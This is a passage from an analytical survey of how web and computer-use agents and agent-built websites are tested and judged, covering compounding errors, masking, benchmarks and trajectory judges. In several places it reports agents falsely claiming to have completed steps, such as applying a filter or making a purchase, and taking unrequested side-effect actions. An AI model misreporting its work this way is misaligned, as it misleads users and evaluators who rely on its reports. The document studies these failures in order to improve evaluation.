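Errors also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in that comparison, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. When they inserted wrong totals into the conversation, accuracy on later turns fell further. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect, so it may matter less for current agents.

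A web agent's mistake can lead to more mistakes in other ways. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Gaur and Lane, 2026) describes an invented shopping run in which one misread click makes every later step wrong. A cookie banner covers the "Add to Cart" button. The agent dismisses the banner, believes it has added the headphones, and later finds an empty cart. Instead of going back, it searches again and starts to check out with a different pair that breaks two of the user's conditions.

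Chen and colleagues therefore call the assumption that errors are independent a useful null model, or baseline for comparison. They cite a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered.

Concentrating errors in a minority of runs can raise the share of runs that have none. Suppose the error rate is 0.5% per step in 80% of runs and 8% in the rest, which averages 2%. About 78% of the low-error runs and 1.5% of the high-error runs complete 50 steps without an error. Overall, 63% of runs are error-free, compared with 36% when every run has a 2% error rate per step.

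LongWebBench reports success for both single steps and whole tasks, which allows a rough check. The middle column below is based on the assumptions that steps are independent and that tasks in the three length groups typically take two, five and eight steps.

| Builder model, given one long screenshot | Steps that succeeded | Tasks expected to succeed | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 86.9% | 53% | 59.4% |
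| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.3% | 54% | 58.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 62.6% | 16% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 60.5% | 15% | 23.7% |

All four models passed more tasks than they would have if steps failed independently, so their failed steps must be concentrated in fewer tasks. The gap is widest for the weaker two models. Failed tasks are also concentrated on fewer pages. With about four tasks per page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass every task on 13% of pages if tasks failed independently, but it did so on 21.8%. The table can't show whether failures cluster because some pages are badly broken or because the tester got lost, since a step fails in either case.

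### Trying again

If each run has a 36% chance of finishing cleanly, at least one of three independent runs will do so 74% of the time. Retries help less if the bad runs recur on the same sites. In the example with two error rates, three attempts would raise the share of flawless sites with at least one clean run from 63% to 95% if bad runs occurred at random, but only to 80% if the same 20% of sites caused trouble every time.

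Accepting the best of three runs also gives a broken site three chances to pass, so a tester with a 10% chance of a false pass per run will pass a broken site 27% of the time. The first attempt may also leave behind a booking that blocks the second, so the tester needs a way to restore the site. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) compared a full reset with resuming failed desktop tasks from various earlier steps, and found that a well-chosen restart point makes better use of a limited number of retries.

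### Charging the builder for the tester's mistakes

Many evaluations, WebTestBench among them, have only two verdicts and count an unfinished run as a failure of the site.

Suppose two builder models both produce flawless booking sites. One site needs 10 actions to make and cancel a booking, and the other needs 30 because it requires more details and shows a summary before the user confirms. With a tester that is 98% accurate per step and never recovers from an error, the first site passes 82% of the time and the second 55%. The tester's errors account for the entire 27-point gap. A builder model trained on these results would learn to drop the summary page, whether or not users found it helpful.

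In the correction formula from the previous section, s is the chance that the tester passes a working feature. Here s is 0.82 for one site and 0.55 for the other, so a single value measured on short tests would undercorrect the results of long ones. Researchers would have to estimate s separately for each range of horizons, preferably on sites they know work. They could also report unfinished runs as a third category, as Salva and Taguelmimt do, although some of those runs will have stopped because the site was broken.

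### When booking fails, cancellation goes untested

A broken site can also stop a test early. If the "Confirm" button on the booking site does nothing, there is no booking to cancel, so the tester can't test the cancel function. This is *masking*, where one fault prevents the test from reaching others. A tester's own mistake can mask features in the same way.

Suppose a test of a booking site has eight checks in a row. The first four are logging in, choosing a slot, filling in the form and confirming the booking. The other four need an existing booking: it appears in the user's list, an overlapping booking is rejected, the user can cancel it, and the freed slot accepts a new booking. The tester makes no mistakes. On site A, only the "Confirm" button is broken. On site B, the "Confirm" button and all four later features are broken. On site C, booking works, but all four later features are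 broken.

| Site | Features that work | Later checks count as failed | Later checks left out | Later checks start from a prepared state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 8 | 3/8 = 38% | 3/4 = 75% | 7/8 = 88% |
| B | 3 of 8 | 3/8 = 38% | 3/4 = 75% | 3/8 = 38% |
| C | 4 of 8 | 4/8 = 50% | 4/7 = 57% | 4/8 = 50% |

Counting unreached checks as failures gives A and B the same score. This is fair from a visitor's point of view, since a visitor can't use the later features of either site. But a developer who sees five failures for site A may look for five bugs when there is only one.

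Leaving out the unreached checks is worse for ranking. Site C does everything that B does and also takes bookings, yet it scores 18 points lower. B's early fault removed four checks that B would have failed, whereas C reached three of them and failed. C's last check is also left out because nobody can cancel a booking. An evaluation that uses this rule should at least report how many checks the tester reached.

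With a prepared state, the tester starts the later checks on a site that already contains a booking. This separates A from B and identifies every fault, but it gives 88% to a site where nobody can book a room. One solution is to report both the share of features that work from a prepared state and whether a user can complete the whole workflow.

The choice of rule also affects agents' scores. Hu and colleagues cite September 2026 leaderboard figures for OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld. The best agents earned 77.7% with partial credit but fully completed only 44.3% of tasks. The same question arises for Rosset and colleagues' verifier when one early error in a recorded run leads to several later ones.

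Preparing a state takes work. Hu and colleagues rebuild one by replaying recorded actions, after switching off automatic updates and other things that could make two replays differ. But replay can't get past a broken "Confirm" button, so someone would have to write the booking directly into the site's database, and sites built by different models may store bookings differently. If the inserted record lacks something the real form would have saved, the cancel function may fail for a reason no user would encounter.

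### Sixty-four million paths

Even a completed workflow covers a tiny part of what users can do. If a page has 20 controls and a user operates one at each of six steps, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible sequences. At 30 seconds per sequence, one tester working nonstop would need about 61 years to try them all.

Most of these sequences, such as pressing the same menu six times, are pointless, and many of the others lead to the same state. But some faults depend on order. The booking site might work until somebody cancels a booking, presses the browser's Back button and confirms the old form again. A tester could try every ordered pair of controls in 400 short runs, which would catch some of these faults but not one that needs three particular steps in a row. A test plan can therefore cover only a few paths, and the remedies below differ mainly in who chooses those paths and how much the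 paths depend on one another.

### Vision2Web's dependency graph

In *Vision2Web*, He, Hong and colleagues (2026; not the WebVoyager team) try to limit masking by how they divide their tests. Their benchmark has 193 tasks in which a builder model receives pictures of a website and, for the larger tasks, written requirements. The 27 largest tasks require a complete site with a database and average 28 test cases each.

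The tests for a site form a directed graph. Each node is a small test, and an arrow from one node to another means the second test depends on the first or uses the state it leaves behind. The researchers cut the graph into workflows that each run in one browser session. They put tests for different parts of a site, such as browsing products and checking out, into separate workflows so that an early fault does not hide everything that follows. Tests that share a page stay together so that the agent does not have to log in again for each one.

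A node that tests behaviour has three parts: an objective, a list of actions and the conditions to check. One published workflow tests a forum:

1. Log in with a phone number and open the page for writing a post.
2. Type a title, choose a topic and a subtopic, and check that the page shows all three.
3. Press "Submit" with the content field empty. The site must refuse and display a message that content is required.
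4. Type some content and submit again. The site must open the new post with the right title and text.

The workflow also checks the page's appearance after the first node. The required message in the third node matters because a "Submit" button that does nothing would also stop the post from going through.

Cutting the graph reduces masking but doesn't remove it. If the title field loses what the user types, the second and fourth nodes fail, and the third probably does too, because the site may show an error about the title instead. The published procedure has no rule for stopping after a failure, so it runs every node on whatever state the previous one left. The functional score is the share of nodes that pass. Within a workflow, this is close to counting unreached checks as failures. The agent also receives the objectives and actions of earlier nodes but not whether they passed, so it may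 treat a failed step as successful.

Cancellation on the booking site could have its own workflow, but that workflow would still need a booking to cancel. Vision2Web partly addresses this by telling builder models to fill each complete site with realistic sample data. A sample booking would let the tester check cancellation even if the "Confirm" button were broken.

People agreed with the agent's verdict on 218 of 250 nodes, or 87.2%. The researchers also repeated the tests of complete sites with a second model as the tester:

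| Builder model | Tested by GLM-4.6V | Tested by GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0 | 19.1 |

No score moved by more than 2.1 points. In FronTalk, where the agent chooses its own actions, changing the tester moved one builder's pass rate by 14 points. The benchmarks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and similar totals can hide different verdicts on individual nodes. Still, this is some evidence that prescribed steps make scores less dependent on the tester.

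Masking may also affect conclusions about builder models. Sites built by Claude Opus 4.5 passed 66.3% of navigation tests but only 43.6% of tests that create, edit or delete records. The researchers conclude that builder models are weak at keeping track of data. That is plausible, but record tests tend to come after a login and a form, so faults in those earlier steps probably account for part of the difference.

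### A reset before every task

LongWebBench breaks the chain more often. It returns the page to its initial state before each task, so a fault in one task can't affect the next. Each task is a list of small steps written in advance, and for each step the software does three things:

1. It gives a model the screenshot, the DOM and a description of the step, and the model names an element and an action.
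2. It performs the action in the browser.
3. It shows a second call to the model the screenshots from before and after, and asks whether the expected change occurred.

The record therefore contains the exact step at which a task failed. Masking can still happen within a task, but most tasks have six steps or fewer.

People and the automatic checker agreed on 89.5% of 455 steps, and agreement stayed above 87% for tasks of every length, so longer tasks do not seem to make single steps harder to judge. However, the annotators were looking at records of the agent's actions, so the agreement rate does not measure the agent's own mistakes. If the agent clicked the wrong button, a person and the checker would agree that the step had failed, and the failure would count against the page.

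The reset is easy because LongWebBench uses pages without a server, a database or real accounts. On the booking site, reloading the page would not delete the bookings, so the tester would also need to restore the database, or use a different room and day for every test. Frequent resets also prevent the tests from finding faults that appear only after long use, such as a list of bookings that breaks when it reaches a second page.

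### Recording what each click achieved

The two methods above divide a test into pieces. WebStep instead records what happened on the site over a whole run. Chung and colleagues define each website as a list of possible states, with rules for which action leads from one state to another. The site renders the visible page from this model. When an agent types a query and presses Enter, the log contains one entry, "search", along with the items the search revealed.

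The log shows differences between agents with similar success rates. Three small agents each completed between 34% and 37% of the tasks. Of the three, UI-TARS found the right item most often, in 49.2% of tasks, but completed only 73.9% of those. GUI-Owl found it in 43.3% of tasks and completed 78.6% of those.

Chung and colleagues also compare a failed run with a successful one on the same task and look for the last state the two runs share. The failed run's next action is where it went wrong. Most often, the agent opened the wrong item's page. In other cases, it acted before it had checked enough details or kept browsing when it should have finished.

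A log like this on the booking site would contain both the Tuesday and the Wednesday booking, which would show that the tester, not the site, made the mistake. It would also show whether a run that ended early had reached the confirmation step.

However, the method needs a site built around such a model, and a newly generated website doesn't have one. The builder model could supply the log, but then a site could log "booking saved" without saving anything. WebStep's sites are more useful for evaluating the tester beforehand. Since the sites work, researchers can measure how often a tester fails on them at different horizons and with different kinds of action, and use those rates to interpret its verdicts on unknown sites. A tester would probably fail more often on a live site, because WebStep's sites update predictably and don't load content in the background.

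### Prescribed steps and free exploration

Vision2Web's guided actions are meant to stop the agent from wandering into unrelated parts of a site or reaching the goal in an unintended way. Vision2Web argues that a loose instruction such as "test the login function" leads to unstable behaviour and results that others can't reproduce. But real users wander too, and a tester that always fills in the form from top to bottom and presses "Confirm" once will miss a bug that makes two bookings on a double click.

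Prescribed tests can cover more than the easy path. The forum workflow includes an incomplete post, and Vision2Web reports that builder models often implement the common path but leave out boundary cases. However, experts can only write tests for mistakes they expect, and Vision2Web does not measure how many unexpected faults its workflows miss. Agents that explore freely can find some of these faults, as they did in CATTest.

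Detailed steps also assume a certain layout. "Click the Log in button in the navigation bar" is a reasonable step when the builder model was given a picture showing that button. If the customer gave only a two-sentence description, the same step could fail a good site that puts the button elsewhere.

Free exploration has its own weakness for comparing builder models, because each site gets a different test. A site may have a short list of bugs because it works well or because the agent got stuck on the first page. For a benchmark score, I would rely on prescribed workflows and use exploration to find new test cases. Once a person has reproduced a fault that an agent found, such as the double booking after a double click, the steps can go into a prescribed workflow that runs on every later site.

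## Judging a recorded run of a hundred steps or more

WebStep uses websites that its researchers built, so its logs show where an agent went wrong. On an existing site, a trajectory judge usually has only the recording. A long run gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, as the compounding-error formula shows, and the judge more chances to overlook one.

### One screenshot out of 120

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a Friday booking and then reserve Room B for Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00. The agent cancels the Friday booking at step 14, spends a long time looking for Room B's calendar, and confirms the new booking at step 118. Only the screenshot after step 14 shows the cancellation. A judge given only the last few screenshots can't check it, while a judge given all 120 has to find the one line of text that shows it.

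Xue and colleagues report that Operator, a web agent OpenAI released in January 2025, often produced more than 100 screenshots per task. They tested a judge that receives only the final screenshot and the list of actions. When it used GPT-4o, its verdicts matched human judgments on 84.7% of runs by SeeAct, an older agent, but on only 71.7% of Operator's. Length may not explain the whole drop, because Operator also succeeded twice as often as SeeAct, and agreement is easier when most runs plainly fail.

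The final screenshot alone is sometimes useless for judging a long run. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the instruction and the last screenshot from long desktop recordings. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful and failed runs, was 49.1%, no better than guessing. It reached 57.7% with the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots.

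### How three judges choose their evidence

As Rosset and colleagues describe it, WebVoyager's judge is a model that receives the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, and returns success or failure in a single step. If there are too many screenshots, it keeps only the last ones, 30 by default. It doesn't receive the list of actions. In the booking run, the judge wouldn't receive the screenshot from step 14, so its only evidence of the cancellation would be the agent's statement that it had cancelled. Xue and colleagues found that false claims in final answers were a main cause of this judge's false passes.

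Their alternative, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. For the booking task, these might be "Friday booking cancelled", "Room B" and "Tuesday, 10:00 to 11:00".
2. A model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. A model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and gives a verdict.

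WebJudge deliberately ignores the agent's final answer, so a false claim there can't affect its verdict. But if the user asked for information, such as a price, WebJudge can't check whether the agent reported it correctly. The second step also needs one model call per screenshot. Xue and colleagues trained a small model to do that step, so a run of any length needs only two calls to a large model. With the small model, WebJudge's agreement with people was 87.0%, compared with 85.7% when o4-mini did every step.

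The Universal Verifier, by Rosset and colleagues, does read the final answer, and it selects screenshots separately for each requirement. It first writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached, from the task alone. It then scores every screenshot against every criterion. A run with T actions and N criteria gives a *relevance matrix* with T + 1 rows and N columns. Four rows for the booking run might look like this (the scores are invented):

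| Screenshot | Friday booking cancelled | Right room and time | New booking confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14: notice that the Friday booking is cancelled | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 110: Room B's calendar with 10:00 to 11:00 selected | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 112: form with the room, day and time | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 118: confirmation of the new booking | 0 | 6 | 10 |

If the verifier kept the three screenshots with the highest totals, it would drop number 14. If it kept the best screenshot in each column, it would keep number 14. The real system keeps several screenshots per criterion and prefers the later one when scores are tied, because a later screenshot is more likely to show the current state.

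Next, a model extracts the evidence from each selected screenshot. The verifier scores the run against the rubric twice, once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, and looks for discrepancies. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. Verifying a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes about 65 model calls, most of them in parallel.

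Selecting the right screenshots doesn't help if the criteria are wrong. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and then songs by any of the performers. An early version of the verifier added three criteria the user hadn't asked for, covering ticket prices, links to the event and links to the songs. The agent failed with 5 out of 9, but would have passed with 5 out of 6 without them. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the verifier's gains during development.

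### Blocked by a login wall

Suppose the booking site asks for a password that the user never supplied. The agent has found Room B and checked that it is free on Tuesday at ten, but it can't continue without the password and tells the user so. The room hasn't been booked, but the agent has done nothing wrong, and a single verdict on the run can't record both facts.

The Universal Verifier therefore gives two. The *outcome* is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The *process score* measures how well the agent acted in the circumstances:

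process score = points earned / points available, summed over the criteria that apply

For the blocked booking, the outcome is a failure, but the agent can still score 100% on process, provided it reports the obstacle clearly. If it claims to have booked the room, it loses process points as well. If it finds another acceptable way to make the booking, the outcome and process verdicts are both positive.

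The words "that apply" matter for tasks with conditions. One user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or a statement that no such flight existed. The verifier counts the price criterion only if there is such a flight. Otherwise it removes that criterion's points from both sums.

The process and outcome measures can differ considerably. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites, a GPT-5 agent succeeded in 64.9% of runs by process and 48.6% by outcome. Obstacles such as login walls explain only part of the 16-point gap. A score of 0.8 is enough to pass on process, so an agent can also pass despite one small mistake that makes the task fail.

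*Cascading errors* are a separate problem. In one task, an agent had to list the members of two boy bands and report the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly reported Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points only for the choice, because the second step was reasonable given what the agent believed. Scoring each step this way is similar to starting the later checks of a website test from a prepared state. It counts each mistake once, but a run that is useless to the user can score well, which is another reason to report the outcome separately.

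A rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do without being asked, so the verifier searches each run for unwanted *side effects*. For example, one user asked an agent to compare the shipping costs of a car part at two shops, and the agent put the part in a cart. A run with a side effect nearly always fails on outcome, while its process score falls in proportion to how serious the side effect is.

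### 1,302 runs and the experts' verdicts

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.) measured how well judges worked in early 2025, using 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks. Six experts labelled each run for success, side effects and pointless repetition. In a sample of runs labelled by two annotators, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed. Some judges accepted the agent's false claims. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim and accepted the run. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after adding it to the cart, and the judge described this as a purchase.

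The benchmarks' own scripted checks had the opposite weakness of rejecting too many successful runs. Of the runs they accepted, 83.8% were successful, but they accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One task asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The agent correctly answered Acadia National Park, but the script rejected the answer because it was a full sentence and not just the name. On WebArena, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's success rate was 55.1% according to experts, 30.8% according to the scripts and 64.1% according to a GPT-4o judge. The scripts also ranked an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL above one based on GPT-4o, while the experts scored the GPT-4o agent nine points higher.

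WebJudge with o4-mini broke the 70% ceiling, reaching 82.0% precision on the same runs, but it did so partly by rejecting more of them. It estimated the Claude agent's success rate on WebArena at 33.3%, almost as low as the scripts' estimate. Precision alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can estimate a success rate.

The experts' labels also depend on what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues took 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had accepted and rejected 8 of them under their own guidelines. In one rejected run, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose an item with a phone screenshot.

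### WebJudge's 85% agreement and 22% false passes

Xue and colleagues report that WebJudge agreed with people on about 85% of runs. Rosset and colleagues tested the same judge with the same model and measured a false-pass rate of 22% on one set of runs and 40% on another.

These figures can be compatible because agreement covers all runs, while the false-pass rate covers only failed runs. Suppose 30% of runs succeed, and a judge accepts all of them plus 22% of the failures. The judge is then correct on 0.30 + 0.78 × 0.70 = 84.6% of runs.

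The original study's published figures are detailed enough to calculate WebJudge's errors. For SeeAct's 300 runs, people counted 92 successes and WebJudge counted 90, but they disagreed on 44 runs, so WebJudge wrongly passed 21 and wrongly failed 23. Across all six agents, it wrongly passed 95 of the 1,094 failed runs (about 9%) and wrongly failed 163 of the 706 successful runs (about 23%). Operator, which made the longest runs, had the highest rate of wrong passes, at 17%.

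WebJudge did worse on the runs that Rosset and colleagues used, agreeing with people only 72% and 64% of the time. A likely reason is that the two studies treated final answers differently. In the original study, people judged each run from the task, actions and screenshots, so both they and WebJudge could overlook a wrong final answer if the rest of the run looked right. Rosset and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure, and their runs came from Fara-7B, a small agent that made many unsupported claims.

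They compared the three judges on 140 runs labelled in-house and 106 labelled by annotators working for the company Browserbase:

| Judge and model | In-house: false passes | In-house: false fails | Browserbase: false passes | Browserbase: false fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
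| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

A newer model made the two older judges much stricter on the in-house runs, so they wrongly accepted fewer failures but wrongly rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier has the fewest false passes in both sets, but it rejects almost a third of successful runs. By the formula for measured scores given earlier, a true gap of 20 points between two agents would appear on the in-house set as about 6 points with WebVoyager's original judge, 9 with WebJudge on o4-mini and 13 with the Universal Verifier.

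The comparison favours the Universal Verifier in two ways. Rosset and colleagues developed it by repeatedly measuring its agreement with the in-house labels, so its score on those labels is partly a score on its own training material. The Browserbase annotators gave their final labels after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning. They had accepted more runs before reading these, and the verifier had rejected 62% of the runs they initially accepted.

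The annotators' changes may well have improved the labels. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator gave it credit for setting the right filters, then reversed that after seeing in the verifier's output that the results included a cheaper car. Of the 34 outcome labels that changed, 31 went from success to failure. People also lose track of evidence in long runs, so the labels they assign without help are an imperfect standard. But a judge can't be fairly measured against labels that its own output influenced.

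Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's lead to how it scores screenshots. The other judges still did worse when given the same model, so the design matters. But no experiment removes the relevance matrix while keeping the rubrics and the separate outcome check, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

### Six questions instead of one

Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*, argue that a single pass-or-fail question is unsuitable for judging long tasks. Their benchmark has 200 tasks on live websites, of which they composed 90 from people's browsing histories, wrote 30 themselves and generated 80 with a language model. One task is to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a real game at each. The strongest agent they tested, based on Claude Opus 4.6, took 81 steps on average.

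Each task has between 3 and 12 rubric items, 6.1 on average. A model checks one item at a time against the whole run. To pass, a run must satisfy every item. On 120 runs by the Opus agent, Jang and colleagues compared this method with WebJudge, which gives one verdict on the whole task:

| Method | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, one verdict per run | 75.2% | 0.508 |
| Rubric, single items | 92.3% | 0.788 |
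| Rubric, all items must pass | 92.6% | 0.849 |

The whole-run result is as reliable as the single items, even though a judge with 92.3% accuracy per item would get all six right in only about 62% of runs if errors were independent. A run fails as soon as one item fails, so once the judge has correctly rejected one item, mistakes on the other items can't change the verdict. The errors may also be concentrated in a few difficult runs.

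The choice of judging method affected the agents' scores unevenly. Jang and colleagues report that the Opus agent had a success rate of 44.5% with the rubric and 37.0% with WebJudge, while the much weaker GPT-5.4-mini had 10.5% and 15.5%. The gap between them was therefore 34 points with the rubric but only 21.5 with WebJudge. Scores for generated websites are compressed in the same way.

The experiment makes a good case for asking several specific questions, but it probably overstates the benefit. The human raters scored the same rubric items as the model, so if the rubric left out a requirement, both would miss it and agree on a wrong verdict. WebJudge, by contrast, had to identify the requirements itself. The rubric still produces one verdict for the whole run, so Jang and colleagues' results count only against asking for that verdict directly.

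A judge can also divide the run instead of the task. In *GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model reads the list of actions and cuts the run into subtasks. A second model examines the screenshots of each subtask and reports whether it succeeded, what went wrong and what the agent should have done. A third model combines these reports into a verdict. If a 60-step run is cut into six parts, the second model looks at only about ten steps at a time.

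On 932 runs from an e-commerce company, GUIDE was right 95.8% of the time and WebJudge 90.5%. WebJudge's accuracy fell from 92.9% on runs under 10 steps to 75.0% on runs of 50 to 80 steps, while GUIDE's stayed between 93% and 98% at every length. Only 18.2% of the longest runs succeeded, so rejecting all of them would have been correct 81.8% of the time, more often than WebJudge was. Xue and colleagues had found that WebJudge stayed fairly accurate on Operator runs of up to 80 steps, so the effect of length evidently depends on the tasks and the agents.

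Splitting the run into subtasks can hide the agent's mistakes, because the first model names each subtask after reading what the agent did. If the agent booked Wednesday instead of Tuesday, the model may name the subtask "book Room B for Wednesday", which the agent did successfully. When Rosset and colleagues let a model write and score a rubric in one step, it similarly wrote criteria to fit the agent's behaviour. Zhai and colleagues guard against this by telling the third model to put the original instruction first.

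### Recordings with their instructions swapped

AgentHorizon, published in October 2026, tests judges on this kind of mistake. Hired annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in one important requirement, then carried out both tasks in each pair and recorded the screen. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other. In one example, the instruction calls for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it as instructed.

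The benchmark has 1,373 items, 523 successes and 850 failures, taken from 166 hours of recordings on Windows, macOS and Linux. The median item has 121 steps and the longest has 358. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction, a judge called about 99% of the recordings successful, whether they had been paired with the correct instruction or a swapped one, so the failed runs look as complete as the successful ones.

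They tested eleven models as judges, eight of them in two forms. A *direct judge* receives all the screenshots and actions at once. An *agentic judge* receives a folder of files and uses tools to search the actions and open the screenshots it chooses. Three of the eight had these results on the 528 hardest items:

| Model | Successes accepted, direct → with tools | Failures rejected, direct → with tools | Balanced accuracy, direct → with tools |
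|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% → 71.8% | 80.7% → 90.0% | 68.6% → 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% → 65.6% | 84.7% → 89.7% | 77.4% → 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% → 75.3% | 61.5% → 65.4% | 77.6% → 70.4% |

On the hard set, GPT-5.5 with tools had the best result of all the judges. The same tools made Qwen stricter, and it lost far more correct acceptances than it gained correct rejections. On the 683 easier items, tools again helped GPT-5.5 (from 84.4% to 92.6%) and slightly hurt Qwen (from 96.0% to 93.6%).

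With tools, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run and Qwen about 6. Success then depends on opening the right ones, which may be harder for a weaker model. But image size also differed. Direct judges received every screenshot reduced to 512 by 332 pixels, and for Qwen the researchers also combined four screenshots into one image. GPT-5.5 may have gained from tools simply because it could see small text more clearly. The software that runs the tools also matters, since Qwen's balanced accuracy was 71.6% with one program and 51.2% with another.

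Judges failed to identify side effects more often than any other type of failure. In one item, a person updated a project board and then also posted the news to an all-staff channel, which the instruction had not requested. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run. Even GPT-5.5 correctly identified only 24.1% of side effects. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a judge that rejected the run for the wrong reason is also counted as missing the side effect.

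It is uncertain how much of this applies to web agents, and the 80.9% figure is not an estimate of accuracy on web tasks. People made the recordings, mostly in desktop applications, so they contain no loops, crashes or abandoned attempts. They also contain no false claims by agents about their own actions, which were a major source of error in AgentRewardBench. An obvious failure is easier to reject than a swapped instruction, but a persuasive false claim could make a web run harder to judge.

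The same kind of mistake can occur in web runs. An agent that books Room B for the wrong Tuesday also produces a smooth run that ends with a confirmation. A judge that often misses a pentagon in place of a triangle will probably miss some wrong dates too. Given the warning that tools can make a judge worse, researchers should test the judge on web runs both with and without tools before choosing a version.

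### Looking at the system after the run

AgentHorizon's tools only help a judge search the recording. Some newer judges can also inspect the system itself.

The verifier in *VeriCUA* first explores the application to learn where it stores its data, then writes a list of requirements and checks them one by one. It can take a new screenshot, open a file or query a database. It treats the agent's statement "I have booked the room" as a claim that needs checking, and a booking found in the database as evidence. One reading of stored data is enough to confirm a requirement, but rejecting it takes two separate pieces of evidence. If the verifier can't settle a mandatory requirement, it may abstain.

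VeriCUA's developers compared it with a judge that gives one verdict from the screenshots, using the same model. They ran both on a set of phone tasks and two sets of desktop tasks:

| Tasks | Accuracy, screenshot judge → VeriCUA | False passes, screenshot judge → VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% → 90.5% | 15.4% → 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% → 79.5% | 27.9% → 13.9% | 78% |
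| ScienceBoard | 71.6% → 86.4% | 24.8% → 5.4% | 70% |

In these figures, an abstention counts as a failed run, which lowers the false-pass rate but can cause false fails. When VeriCUA did not abstain, it was right in 89% to 95% of cases.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in *AJ-Bench*. They replayed agents' recorded actions on files, databases and office documents to rebuild the final state, and let a judge inspect it. For web research tasks, the judge could run its own searches. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs. With tools, the F1 score of GPT-5 mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1. If about half the runs are successes, a judge that accepts every run would score 67, which is higher than GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored without tools.

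Longer reasoning was less useful. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at its lowest reasoning setting, 76.0 at the middle one and 73.8 at the highest. Allowing more interactions with the environment raised DeepSeek's scores on every kind of task Shi and colleagues tried. This fits the earlier finding that a web agent gains more from extra steps than from extra reasoning, because steps bring in new information. It may also explain why AgentHorizon's tools had mixed effects, since they gave the judge only information already in the recording.

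No judge in either study could inspect a website after an agent had used it. VeriCUA had only the recordings of the WebArena runs, and its accuracy on them was 82.7%, against 81.3% for the next best judge. It had to fall back on a first impression for 23% of the runs. Shi and colleagues left out questions about shopping and travel because prices and pages change too quickly.

A judge of runs on existing sites normally can't query the site's database. It could instead use the agent's login to open the user's list of bookings and see whether the room is booked, without relying on the agent's report. VeriCUA permits only commands that read data, but on a website even a check can change something. If the judge selected a slot in the calendar to find out whether it was taken, and it was still free, the site would hold it for ten minutes and keep everyone else from booking it.

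## Pages that change while the agent is deciding

The booking site holds a selected slot for ten minutes, and the hold expires whether or not anyone touches the page. Many pages change on their own like this, and agents are slow to notice. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* that a typical agent takes one screenshot every three to five seconds and sees nothing in between.

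### Four kinds of change on the booking site

With *delayed loading*, part of the page arrives late and then stays. The calendar might be empty for two seconds while the browser fetches the bookings. A tester that looks after one second may report that the room is free all week. It should wait until the bookings have arrived, and waiting longer does no harm. Kong and colleagues found that agents easily mistake such delays for defects.

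A *transient state* is something the page shows only briefly, such as the booking site's three-second confirmation notice. The tester has to look while the notice is visible, then look again to check that it goes away.

Judging *continuous motion* takes more than two screenshots. If the calendar slides sideways for half a second when the user moves to the next week, the tester has to judge whether the slide is smooth. It also has to time its clicks, because a click during the slide may land on the wrong day.

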